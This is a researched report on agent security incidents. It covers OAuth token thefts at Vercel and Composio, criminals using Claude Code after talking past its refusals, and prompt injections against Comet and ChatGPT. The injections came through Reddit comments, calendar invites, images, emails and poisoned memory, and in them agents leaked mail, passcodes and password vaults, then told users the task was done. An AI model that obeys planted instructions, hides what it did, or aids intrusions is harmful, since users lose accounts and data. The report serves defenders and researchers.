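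Cancelling one token was not enough to end the thief's access. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth app so that other organisations could look for it, and Google deleted the account behind the app, according to a security executive quoted by Help Net Security. The thief had also read keys that opened databases and services outside Vercel. Vercel told customers to replace each key, warning that deleting their projects, or even their whole account, would not make the keys safe. When Vercel searched its logs more widely, it found a few more compromised accounts, as well as some that intruders seemed to have entered by unrelated means. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after the disclosure.

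The office suite probably gave the thief little more reach than ordinary access would have. Someone with the employee's Google password and second factor could have followed the same path from the Workspace account to Vercel. But the suite gave a small company's servers standing access to a much larger company's systems, and the thief needed neither the password nor the second factor. Of the five measures of damage, detection changed most, because Google would expect requests from an app the employee had approved.

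### Composio, where the intruder got in through an agent

Composio supplies connectors that developers use to build their own agents. It therefore holds tokens for the developers' users, many of whom have presumably never heard of it. Composio (2026) disclosed a break-in on 21 May.

According to Composio, the attacker tried many attacks generated by a language model until one gained a foothold in an internal agent that monitored the company's systems and reported faulty connectors. The attacker used that agent, a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, to reach other systems that repair connectors automatically, and eventually ran code in the environment where customers' tools run.

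Composio listed about 5,040 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were to GitHub and 12 to Gmail. The rest were spread across two dozen services, and many were the company's own test accounts. Composio said the leaked connections made up 0.3 per cent of its active connections, which implies that it had around 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a store of 5,241 API keys, the password-like strings that customers' programs use to access Composio.

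The thief in the Composio breach had hours of access, compared with at least ten days for the thieves who held Drift's tokens. Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), a notice from a company that relied on Composio for some of its agents' connections, puts the start of the possible exposure about two hours earlier.

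The cleanup took much longer than the theft. Composio revoked all users' GitHub tokens, then whatever tokens it could across about 100 other services. It deleted every Composio API key created before the night of 22 May, which broke customers' products until they made new keys. It also asked more than 50 other providers to look for exposed credentials. Composio had no way to revoke access for some connections, under 5 per cent of the total. Google, for instance, refuses revocation requests for some apps that a company's administrator has approved, so the administrator has to remove the app. Most keys that users had typed in by hand also stayed valid until the users cancelled them with the issuing service.

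Hyperagent warned its customers that disconnecting an account on its settings page deleted the credential from Hyperagent but did not revoke access at the provider. The same warning applies to most agents. Someone who clicks "disconnect" after a breach could easily think that a stolen copy of the credential has stopped working, when it stops only once the provider cancels it.

Composio has not said whether the attacker read anyone's email or private code. It did find that the attacker had used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens to enter other internal systems, which let people sign in through an emailed link. So although twelve mailboxes are far fewer than 5,001 GitHub connections, each mailbox can give an attacker access to other accounts.

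Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a sponsored article by the email-security vendor Material, describes the two breaches as "the same attack, run twice", with a stolen OAuth token as the entry point. That description fits Vercel, but Composio says its attacker got in through the monitoring agent and took the tokens afterwards. Both breaches, like Drift, involved a supplier that stored other people's keys. Another example followed three weeks later. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, on 11 June an attacker used a stolen GitHub key to plant code in the service that connects Klue, a business-software company, to its customers' systems, and collected the customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce.

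### Why a token can outlive a password

When an owner approves a connector, the provider checks the password once and then issues two tokens. The access token lets the app into the account but expires soon, often within an hour. The refresh token lasts longer, and the app uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires. From then on the provider checks only the tokens, so changing the password ends the app's access only if the provider also cancels the tokens.

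Providers differ on this. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* says that most refresh tokens last 90 days by default and are replaced at each use, so an app that stays in use keeps its access. When a user changes their password, Microsoft revokes the tokens that apps on the user's own devices obtained with the old password, but not those issued to "confidential clients", which are apps that run on a server and hold their own secret. An agent's cloud connector is normally an app of this type. A thief also needs the app's secret to renew such a token, but someone who has broken into the app's servers may find both. If an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, the server apps' tokens keep working, but a reset in the Entra admin centre revokes them. The dependable remedy is the separate command that revokes all of a user's refresh tokens.

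Google is stricter about mail. Its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that changing a password cancels the access and refresh tokens of apps that can read the user's mail, with a few exceptions such as scripts written in Google's Apps Script. A help page from Nylas, which sells mail and calendar connections, *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, explains that a token covering only the calendar stays valid. After a break-in, a Gmail user who changes the password probably cuts off a thief's mail connector but may leave the calendar open. Material's claim that OAuth tokens survive password resets and don't expire is too broad, but it is true often enough that a reset alone isn't a reliable defense.

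In the Vercel case these rules may hardly have mattered, because the employee had no reason to change a password before someone noticed the theft. Tokens that expire quickly help even when nobody notices a theft. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) describes a Vercel product in which an agent's software requests a token only when it needs one, with permissions for the current task, and the token soon expires. This is an advertisement, and its comparison assumes that stored tokens never expire, although Microsoft's do. An intruder who controls the running software could also presumably request new tokens for as long as the intrusion lasts. But tokens copied from a server in March would be useless in April, so Context.ai's late discovery would have done much less harm.

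### When a thief takes over the AI account

A thief who logs in to someone's account at an AI company gets more than a list of tokens, because the account is already set up to use them. Depending on the product, the thief inherits:

- the chat history, with every contract, medical question or password the owner has pasted into it
- the agent's memory, which summarises the owner's habits and contacts, and which the thief can change
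- connectors, with the permissions the owner has already approved
- websites where the agent's cloud browser is still logged in
- scheduled tasks, which go on running and which the thief can rewrite

A stolen mailbox has no real equivalent of an agent's chat history and memory. A thief who wants to impersonate the mailbox's owner to a bookkeeper has to work out from old messages who the bookkeeper is and how the two usually write to each other. An agent that has handled their messages for months can tell the thief both in one answer.

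Several safeguards still limit what the thief can do. If a website has ended its session, the thief must log in again, perhaps with a code from the owner's phone. Products that hide passwords from the model also hide them from whoever directs it, and a service may require another check before changing a password or moving money. Some connections are read-only, as ChatGPT's finance feature was at launch. Approval prompts, however, help little when the thief is answering them.

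There are few published cases of thieves taking over a person's AI account and using its connectors. Such thefts may still be common but go unrecognized, because the victim's bank or mail provider would see only activity by an approved agent, and a victim who noticed missing money might never trace it to the AI account.

Evidence that thieves hold the necessary credentials is easier to find. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by Okta, which sells login systems, examines a collection of infostealer data released on 2 August 2026. The collection contained 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them set by OpenAI's websites. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may be able to use it to enter the account if it hasn't expired. On the day of the release, 1,843 tokens were still valid, counting both the encrypted ones and another, unencrypted type. Okta did not report how many of the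 valid tokens were OpenAI's, or whether anyone used them.

The best-documented motive for stealing AI credentials is computing power. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models at somebody else's expense. According to Unit 42, a research group at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, stolen access brings quick money because processing power is scarce and expensive, and an account without a spending limit can run up a huge bill. A stolen developer key usually lets the thief use a model but doesn't open anyone's mailbox, so counting these thefts as break-ins to connected personal accounts would be a mistake.

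### A worked comparison

A simple formula helps to separate what an agent adds from what a thief could do anyway:

expected loss = chance of compromise × accounts reached × harmful actions completed before someone stops them × average loss per action

The example below counts actions per account and uses the chance over one year. **All the numbers are invented.** An imaginary owner has a mailbox and eight other accounts whose passwords anyone with access to the mailbox can reset. The owner's agent is connected to the mailbox and four of those eight accounts. Each harmful action costs $40.

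| Route (invented figures) | Chance per year | Accounts reached | Harmful actions per account | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen mailbox, thief works by hand | 1% | 9 | 5 | $18.00 |
| Stolen mailbox, thief brings an agent | 1% | 9 | 8 | $28.80 |
| Stolen AI account connected to the mailbox | 1% | 10 | 8 | $32.00 |
| Hijacked agent, nothing stolen | 2% | 5 | 1 | $4.00 |

A thief who controls the owner's mailbox can already reach nine accounts. Also taking over the AI account adds only that account, because its connectors lead to accounts the thief could have opened with a password reset. The extra account is worth $3.20 a year in this example. Speed makes a bigger difference, $10.80, but the thief can get it by using their own agent on the stolen mailbox, so that difference depends little on whether the owner uses an agent.

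The third row also assumes that the thief can read password-reset messages through the mail connector. If the AI company blocks this, the thief reaches only the AI account and the five accounts connected to it, and the expected loss falls to $19.20. A stolen AI account would then be less dangerous than a mailbox stolen by a thief who has an agent.

A stranger's email that hijacks a user's agent can reach five accounts. This is the smallest figure in the table, but all of it comes from having an agent. Without one, the same email would reach no accounts unless it tricked the user into giving away a password. Researchers demonstrated this kind of hijacking on Perplexity's Comet browser, using text on a web page.

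The $4 estimate also depends heavily on two guesses. If attacks succeeded against 9 per cent of owners a year instead of 2, the loss from hijacking would match the loss from the thief who works by hand. If the agent completed five harmful actions per account instead of one, because the owner had turned off confirmations, the loss would be $20. An attacker can also send the same message to a million agents for very little money, whereas a thief has to obtain a credential for each mailbox.

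Multiplying averages like this gives the right answer only if the four quantities vary independently. They probably don't, since an attack that goes unnoticed tends to reach more accounts and do more harm in each. The formula is therefore likely to underestimate the worst cases. The dollar amounts also don't capture the loss of a private letter. The comparison is useful mainly for showing which number a safeguard changes. For example, short-lived tokens reduce the chance that a stolen credential still works, and narrow permissions reduce the number of accounts reached.

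### Attackers who bring their own agent

Thieves have already used agents of their own. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude helped collect credentials and get into networks, then read the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand.

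The saving in labour is clearest in this last job. The Drift thieves could use ordinary software to search the stolen data for passwords and keys, because keys have a recognisable form. But deciding what a hospital would pay to keep a file private means reading the file and the hospital's accounts. Until recently a person had to do that, so criminals who had stolen more data than they had time to read left most of it unread.

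In its second account, from November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions per target. The operators got past Claude's refusals by presenting the operation as legitimate security testing. Claude's tasks included sorting stolen credentials and finding out what they gave access to.

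If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to check Claude's results. It sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, or labelled public information as a secret discovery. Checking also takes up the time of the group's most skilled people.

Outside researchers doubted parts of the espionage report. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that let other organisations look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Critics also noted that the hackers used common, freely available tools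 and mostly failed. Anthropic benefits when people think Claude is powerful and the company is vigilant. No outsider can verify the 80 to 90 per cent figure, and it isn't clear what unit of work Anthropic was counting. These objections are weaker against the more modest claim that an agent did a large share of the routine work, since such agents do this for programmers every day.

The 2026 breaches add some evidence that attackers use AI, though less than the companies' statements might suggest. Rauch believed that Vercel's attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI" because they were fast and knew Vercel's systems, but the same might be true of a well-prepared human team. Composio was more specific about attacks generated by a language model. It also published the attacker's internet addresses, which help victims search their logs but can't show how much of the work a model did.

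There is firmer evidence from India that agents speed up attacks. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), CERT-In, India's computer-emergency agency, found that agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours in a campaign against financial companies. In other intrusions, it saw groups of agents working in parallel, adjusting when something blocked them, and using valid credentials to get further into networks. CERT-In did not disclose how much money the victims lost. Another Indian agency described unauthorised transfers worth tens of millions of rupees, but said the attackers got in through unpatched or badly configured systems, so not all of the attacks began with stolen credentials.

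Many organisations would not notice a theft within a few hours, let alone replace their keys. Context.ai took weeks to learn that it had lost its users' tokens. Composio reacted within a day but was still finding credentials to revoke three days later.

AI companies can refuse to sell their most capable models to unvetted customers, but this works only if attackers open accounts in their own names. An attacker who runs an agent on a stolen key appears in the company's records as the key's owner, and Arghire's report suggests that stolen keys are not hard to get.

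## Perplexity's Comet: web pages that command a logged-in browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser in July 2025. Comet's agent works in the same browser where the user reads mail, shops and banks, so an attacker who hijacks it by prompt injection can get into accounts where the user is logged in. Security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks, in most cases after the user made a routine request, such as asking for a summary.

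### From a Reddit comment to a one-time passcode

One early demonstration came from Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing an agent of its own. In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described an attack that began with a comment on Reddit. The comment contained instructions for the agent behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The attack then took six steps:

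1. The user opened the Reddit page and clicked Comet's button for summarising it.
2. Comet passed the page's text to its language model, hidden comment included, without separating it from the user's request.
3. The agent followed the comment's instructions, opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address there.
4. It went to Perplexity's login page through a variant of the web address. The browser treated the variant as a different site, where the user was not logged in, so the agent could ask for a one-time passcode.
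5. Perplexity emailed the passcode. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read it.
6. The agent posted the email address and the passcode as a reply to the Reddit comment.

Anyone who read the reply in time could log in to the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after the first click and needed no unusual settings. They only had to be logged in to Perplexity and Gmail, and presumably Reddit, since the agent posted there. The passcode gave no protection because the agent could read the mailbox it was sent to. An attacker could try the same steps on other services that email login codes.

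Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity issued a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was closed, and Brave published its account a week later. Brave then added an update saying that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and that it had reported the problem again. Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* reports that Perplexity maintained it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Both companies could be right, since a fix can stop one version of an attack while a reworded version still works.

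### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers have a same-origin policy, which keeps one site from reading another. A page's origin is the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in its address. A script (code that a page runs in the visitor's browser) can normally read data only from its own origin. If someone has a bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another, the hostile site's script can't read the bank page. Origins must match exactly. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of example.com and www.example.com, which are different origins.

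The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a person from copying text on one site and pasting it into another, because the person presumably means to do it. Comet's agent moves data the same way. It opens Gmail as the user would, keeps what it reads in the model's context, and later types it into Reddit. No script from Reddit accesses Gmail, so the browser doesn't block the transfer.

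Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against such attacks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) say more precisely, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, that the policy becomes only as strong as the agent's own defences against prompt injection. They tested seven browsers with AI assistants in early 2026. When they asked Comet to summarise a page, its agent also read whatever the page had embedded from other sites. A hostile page could therefore embed a private one and get the agent to type the combined summary into a form. They carried out this attack in full only on ChatGPT Atlas, but found that Comet met the preconditions. The attack works only if the private site lets other sites embed it. Perplexity had not replied to their report when the paper appeared.

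Some other browsers gave their assistants much less access. Firefox's AI mode received only the text of the main page, after the user clicked a button, and did not act on websites. That text is enough to summarize a Reddit thread, but Comet's summary button started an agent that could also open Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib questioned why the agent needed that ability.

Wang and colleagues did complete such leaks on Comet, using imitation websites. In each run, the agent handled private information on one site and then visited another where the researchers had planted instructions. When the second site was an imitation Google Form, Comet copied the private data into it in 87 of 90 runs across three language models. The figures were lower on imitation Reddit and Discord pages, perhaps because an attacker controls everything on their own form but not on those pages. The tests did not measure how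 often real pages attack users.

The same researchers built a defence called SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data the agent reads with its origin, keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data, and asks the user before the agent writes the data to a different origin. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser, it stopped every leak in their tests and increased running time by about 2 to 6 per cent. It would probably have interrupted the Reddit attack at step 4, when the agent took an email address from one origin to a login page on another. But it would also ask when a user wants the agent to copy a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form, so the user would have to judge which transfers are hostile.

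### Stealing Gmail before launch

Perplexity knew about this danger before releasing Comet because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five attacks from April 2025. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server after the user asked Comet to summarize the attacker's page. The user had to be logged in to Gmail, and the write-up mentions no other required setting.

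In one attack, the attacker presented the page's text as an article split into pieces, which the agent had to collect from different addresses. One of these addresses redirected to Gmail. The agent collected the inbox as though it were part of the article, then sent it to the attacker inside a web address. In an ordinary browser, the same redirect would only have shown the user their own inbox. Other attacks presented the instructions as a security check or a message from the user.

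One page contained a fake system warning with several accidental spelling mistakes, and the agent obeyed it. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This is only one example, but it suggests that even testers have trouble predicting which wording will get past a trained model.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch." Yet in July Brave got into Gmail through another request for a summary. Perplexity may well have blocked the five attacks that Trail of Bits wrote, but web pages could still command its browser.

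### Instructions in pictures and links

In October 2025 Brave published a second finding, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* by Chaikin and Sahib. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint blue on yellow. A person could hardly see the words, but Comet's software extracted them and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss them.

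The user had to take the screenshot and ask a question. In the demonstration, which Willison describes, the user asked who the author was. Brave says the instructions could then direct the agent's browser tools, but it doesn't list any stolen data, so this is weaker evidence of damage than the passcode theft. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Brave's timeline includes no reply or fix.

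*Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes an attack devised by the security firm LayerX that put the instructions in a link. The user only had to click the link, and the page it opened didn't need to contain any malicious text. The instructions made Comet search its memory and connected services, such as Gmail and the user's calendar, and send the results to the attacker in an encoded form that got past Comet's checks on outgoing data. The attack could expose emails and appointments that Comet had already helped with, even if the user had no other tab open.

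### A calendar invitation that opens a password vault

In September 2025 the password manager 1Password announced a partnership with Perplexity and told Comet users that "credentials stay private, even when engaging with AI features." Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, set out to test 1Password with Comet.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that arrived as a calendar invitation. The top showed normal meeting details, and the instructions for the agent were far below, where few people would scroll. The attack worked only if the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation. The agent then worked in a side panel while the user went on looking at the calendar.

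The attack also required 1Password's browser extension to be installed and unlocked. By default, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically logged the browser in to 1Password's website. Someone who unlocked it in the morning to check their bank balance could therefore have left the vault open to the agent until the afternoon.

In the first version of the attack, the agent searched the vault for a login, revealed the password, and opened a web address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the username and password. The browser treated this as an ordinary page visit and did not ask for approval. Comet then told the user that it had finished with the meeting.

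The second version took over the whole 1Password account. Logging in to 1Password on a new device requires the account password and a Secret Key, a code created on the user's own device. The agent let the extension fill in the current password, changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen, and sent the attacker the email address and Secret Key. The attacker could then log in from another computer, unless the owner had set up a second factor.

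From there the damage could spread to every account in the vault. 1Password's reply, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), points out that the extension gives access to one item at a time and has no command for exporting everything. This limits the first version of the attack, because the agent has to open the items one by one, but it does little against the second, in which the attacker logs in as the owner and no longer needs the agent.

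A stolen vault is also worse than a stolen mailbox in one respect, because the thief already knows the passwords. A thief with only the mailbox has to reset each account's password, which locks the owner out and may alert them. People also keep recovery codes in their vaults, and 1Password can fill in two-factor codes, so some vaults contain both the password and the second factor. Accounts whose second factor is on a separate phone or security key are safer. After a takeover, the owner has to recover the vault and then change every password in it, and the attacker can use any of them in the meantime.

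A second factor on the 1Password account itself would have stopped the attacker from logging in after the second version of the attack. Single sign-on, where an employer's system controls the login, would have stopped the agent from changing the password. Neither would have prevented the first version, because the vault was already open.

Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password decided the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability in its product, but by 30 January 2026 it had added a way to turn off automatic sign-in. Users could also make the extension ask before filling in a login. On 13 February, Perplexity announced that it had improved its detection of injected instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users bar the agent from sites they choose. Barring the agent from 1Password's site is the most reliable of these measures because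 it works however persuasive the injected text is. But when Zenity published its account, users had to turn on that block themselves, 1Password's automatic sign-in was still on by default, and a typical user of both products had probably never heard of either setting.

1Password later chose a safer design for Anthropic's agent. According to its *About the security of 1Password for Claude*, the agent asks for a login, the user approves in a separate desktop app, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to the model. A web page can't use the browser to click a button in that app.

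Zenity also used a calendar invitation to make Comet open files on the user's computer and send out their contents. Perplexity responded by changing the browser's code to stop the agent from opening local file addresses, whatever the prompt, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated an invitation that took over a whole PC through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported that the takeover relied on Comet's ability to read and write local files, and that Perplexity has since fixed the problem. Bargury's team also found serious flaws in the other AI browsers it tested.

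### BioShocking: a puzzle that ends in a login theft

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking, which worked on Comet, Atlas, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user had to visit a malicious page and ask the agent to solve a puzzle that accepted only wrong answers, such as 5 for 2 + 2. After the agent had adapted to these rules, the final step sent it to an address that redirected to a code repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in. The agent copied a username and password from a file in the repository and entered them in the puzzle.

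LayerX thinks that once an agent accepts the game's rules, it stops applying its safety rules to what it does next. That may be right, but the publication doesn't describe testing the same redirect on a page without a puzzle. Trail of Bits had already used a redirect, without a game, to get Comet to read Gmail.

In the introduction to its original publication, LayerX writes that the method can get an agent to change passwords or install malware, but the publication demonstrates only an agent copying login details from a plain-text file. The researchers had put the file in a test repository, and no real user had a password stolen.

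LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025 and lists the response as "Closed / ignored". It lists OpenAI's fix as successful, Anthropic's as failed, and the other three companies as not having responded. Android Authority also reported that Perplexity closed the matter without a fix, but it relied on LayerX. LayerX doesn't say when it last tested Comet, so its publication doesn't show that the attack still worked in June 2026, eight months after the report.

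### The same page in an ordinary browser

Even in an ordinary browser, a malicious page can imitate a bank's login page and collect what the visitor types, or persuade the visitor to run a harmful command, a trick known as ClickFix. Zenity named its Comet attacks PleaseFix because they apply this trick to the agent, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026). A fake bank page gets one password from a visitor who makes a mistake, whereas the hidden Reddit comment got into two accounts when the user merely asked for a summary. Without an agent, the comment would have been strange text that most readers never opened.

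A page can also get past the same-origin policy in an ordinary browser by exploiting a software flaw. Comet had such a flaw too. *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*, by sudi, traces it to the way the assistant's extension accepted messages from Perplexity's own websites. Programmers can fix this flaw, unlike prompt injection, by correcting the code.

An agent can also fall for an ordinary scam that contains no hidden instructions. Tom's Hardware reported that the security company Guardio got Comet to buy a fake Apple Watch from a shop that a person would probably have recognised as a sham. Guardio also got Comet to follow a link in an obvious phishing email. If the user has left the purchase to the agent, no person checks the shop before the payment goes through.

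Comet was also worse than ordinary browsers at blocking known scam sites, at least at first. Perlov and Warburg (2025), in *LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable*, tried 100 recent phishing pages. Microsoft Edge stopped 54, Chrome 47 and Comet 7. The 85 per cent in the title matches the drop in pages blocked, from Chrome's 47 to Comet's 7. Comet let through about 75 per cent more pages than Chrome, 93 against 53. LayerX sells a browser add-on that it says stops 98 per cent of such pages. The test measured the browser's built-in filter, which Perplexity could improve without changing the agent.

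### Perplexity's defences

By the end of 2025, Perplexity had several layers of protection. According to Evoke Security (2025), Comet asks for the user's approval before it sends an email, changes the calendar or places an order, and warns the user when it detects something suspicious. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, however, reports that Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated" and that no published safety evaluation of it was found. The survey may have covered an earlier version, or the prompts may have appeared too rarely to be noticed.

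Requiring approval before the agent sends email would not have stopped the Gmail or vault thefts, because the agent only read pages and then opened a web address containing the stolen data. A browser that asked permission for every page visit would be unusable.

Perplexity also trained a detector, BrowseSafe, to find malicious instructions in web pages. According to AI News, it reached an F1 score of about 0.91 on Perplexity's own test set. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Perplexity recommends using the detector with other safeguards. The company's submission to NIST, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), calls the separation of code from data "the linchpin of defense" for web applications, and a detector doesn't provide that separation.

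The protection may also vary between customers. *Perplexing* reports that Comet's answers became faster and simpler when ActiveFence's testers hit a usage limit. ActiveFence suspected that Perplexity was switching free requests to a smaller model. If so, and if the smaller model was easier to fool, free users had weaker protection even though their browsers were logged in to just as many accounts.

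### Demonstrations and real victims

All of these attacks were demonstrations, and none of the publications identifies a real user who lost money or data. Perplexity also said, in response to Brave's first report, that it knew of no compromised data. Criminals may have had little reason to target Comet while it had few users and ordinary phishing still worked.

As with stolen AI accounts, victims may not have realised what happened. In the vault attack, the user saw only a report that the meeting was settled.

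## ZombieAgent and other attacks that arrive by email

Most of the attacks on Comet began only after the user opened a page the attacker had prepared. An attacker can instead send an email straight to the inbox, which the agent reads. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used emails to make agents leak private messages, store false memories and send passwords to strangers.

### Why a mailbox is hard to delegate

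A mailbox takes in more text from strangers than most accounts do. Outsiders can write almost nothing into a bank account, for example, except a payment reference. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that people expect an agent to read, remember and act on their mail.

The owner doesn't have to open the hostile message, either. The security firm PromptArmor left one unopened in an inbox and got an AI email assistant to leak parts of more than 40 emails in a single response.

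Access to a mailbox can also let an attacker into other accounts, as in the passcode theft through Comet. Cyber Security News (2026) reports Zenity's finding that an attacker who could read one login email in Gmail could log in to the owner's Claude.ai account.

*Agentic Email* describes one person who, as a precaution, gives the agent read-only access to the mail and no internet connection. The agent can draft replies but can't send them. This blocks the obvious ways for data to leave, though the owner has to read each draft with some care. The article also warns that some "very senior and powerful people" are setting up email agents and risking major breaches.

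### ShadowLeak, the earlier finding

The security company Radware reported its first email attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the attack worked on deep research, ChatGPT's report-writing tool, when the user had given the tool access to Gmail and the web. The attacker sent a routine-looking message about a company restructuring, with instructions in text too small or faint for a person to notice. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read the attacker's message along with a genuine one containing an employee's name and address. It then put those details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it without asking the user.

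The agent refused Radware's first attempts, including a plain request to send the data to an outside address. The researchers studied the agent's displayed reasoning, worked out which tools it had, and rewrote the email until the attack succeeded every time. A criminal could practise in the same way on their own ChatGPT account. Finding an email that works may take dozens of drafts, but the victim receives only the final one, and the attacker can reuse it on other people.

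In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's browser leaked the data by loading an image, so an employer had some chance of spotting the request on its network. ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the employer could not detect it by monitoring its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### Theft through an email or a file

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it could no longer add stolen data to them. On 26 September Radware reported a way around this restriction that used only complete addresses supplied in the attacker's email. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes four forms of attack on ChatGPT and its connectors.

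The first form resembles ShadowLeak. The attacker sends an email, the user asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and ChatGPT leaks the data before the user sees an answer. Radware calls this "zero-click" because the user never has to click on the hostile message, though the user still had to ask ChatGPT about the mailbox. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced tasks that start whenever a Gmail message arrives. If a similar flaw turned up again, an attacker using these tasks would not have to wait for the user to ask.

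In the second form, the instructions are in a file that the user has to share with ChatGPT. This is closer to an ordinary malicious attachment, except that the file needs no program code. A plain text document is enough, and people have good reason to think such documents are safe.

### Instructions that stay in memory

The third form made the attack last by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had anticipated this, so ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connector there, and it would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still use a connector after reading its memory, and that a shared file could change that memory.

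The researchers' file planted two rules in ChatGPT. The first was to look for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT followed the attacker's emailed instructions before answering each question, even in a new chat. The attacker could presumably change those instructions by sending another email with the same subject line.

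Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. This attack works without any data leaving the account, so blocking suspicious links would not prevent it.

Radware (2026) suggests in its press release that a single malicious email could start the whole process, but in the company's technical account, the memory attack also needed a file from the user.

Later research on other agents achieved this with one email. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write such emails by having it practise on an imitation agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the victim's agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later session. Their emails succeeded in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4. They succeeded in 71.4 per cent of cases on an agent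 built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit and running Sonnet 4.6. The researchers assumed that users see neither the agent's use of tools nor its memory files, which seems realistic for people who talk to their agent through a chat app.

A user who reads the agent's memory may still not recognise a false entry. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives an example in which an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. A person can be tricked into making the same change in an address book, but they usually know they made it.

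### Spread from inbox to inbox

In the fourth form, the email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the same email to each address. The attack could spread through a company this way, since most work inboxes contain many colleagues' addresses.

Such an attack grows only if enough recipients use a vulnerable agent. If each inbox yielded a hypothetical 50 addresses, more than one recipient in 50 would need to have connected ChatGPT to their email and ask it about their inbox. That is plausible in an office where everyone has the same assistant, but much less certain among the public. OpenAI could also stop the spread everywhere by changing its service, whereas older email worms survived on every computer whose owner had not installed the fix.

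The emails in this attack came from the attacker's server, but Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a Zenity demonstration in which the agent itself sent the messages. The researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the page made the browser open WhatsApp and invite every contact to sign up. An invitation from a friend's account is more likely to persuade someone than one from a stranger. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in 2026.

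Pascal Geenens, who leads threat intelligence at Radware, said attackers were "already exploiting" companies' inability to see what agents do in the cloud. The press release names no victim, and its legal notice cites this remark as an example of a forward-looking statement.

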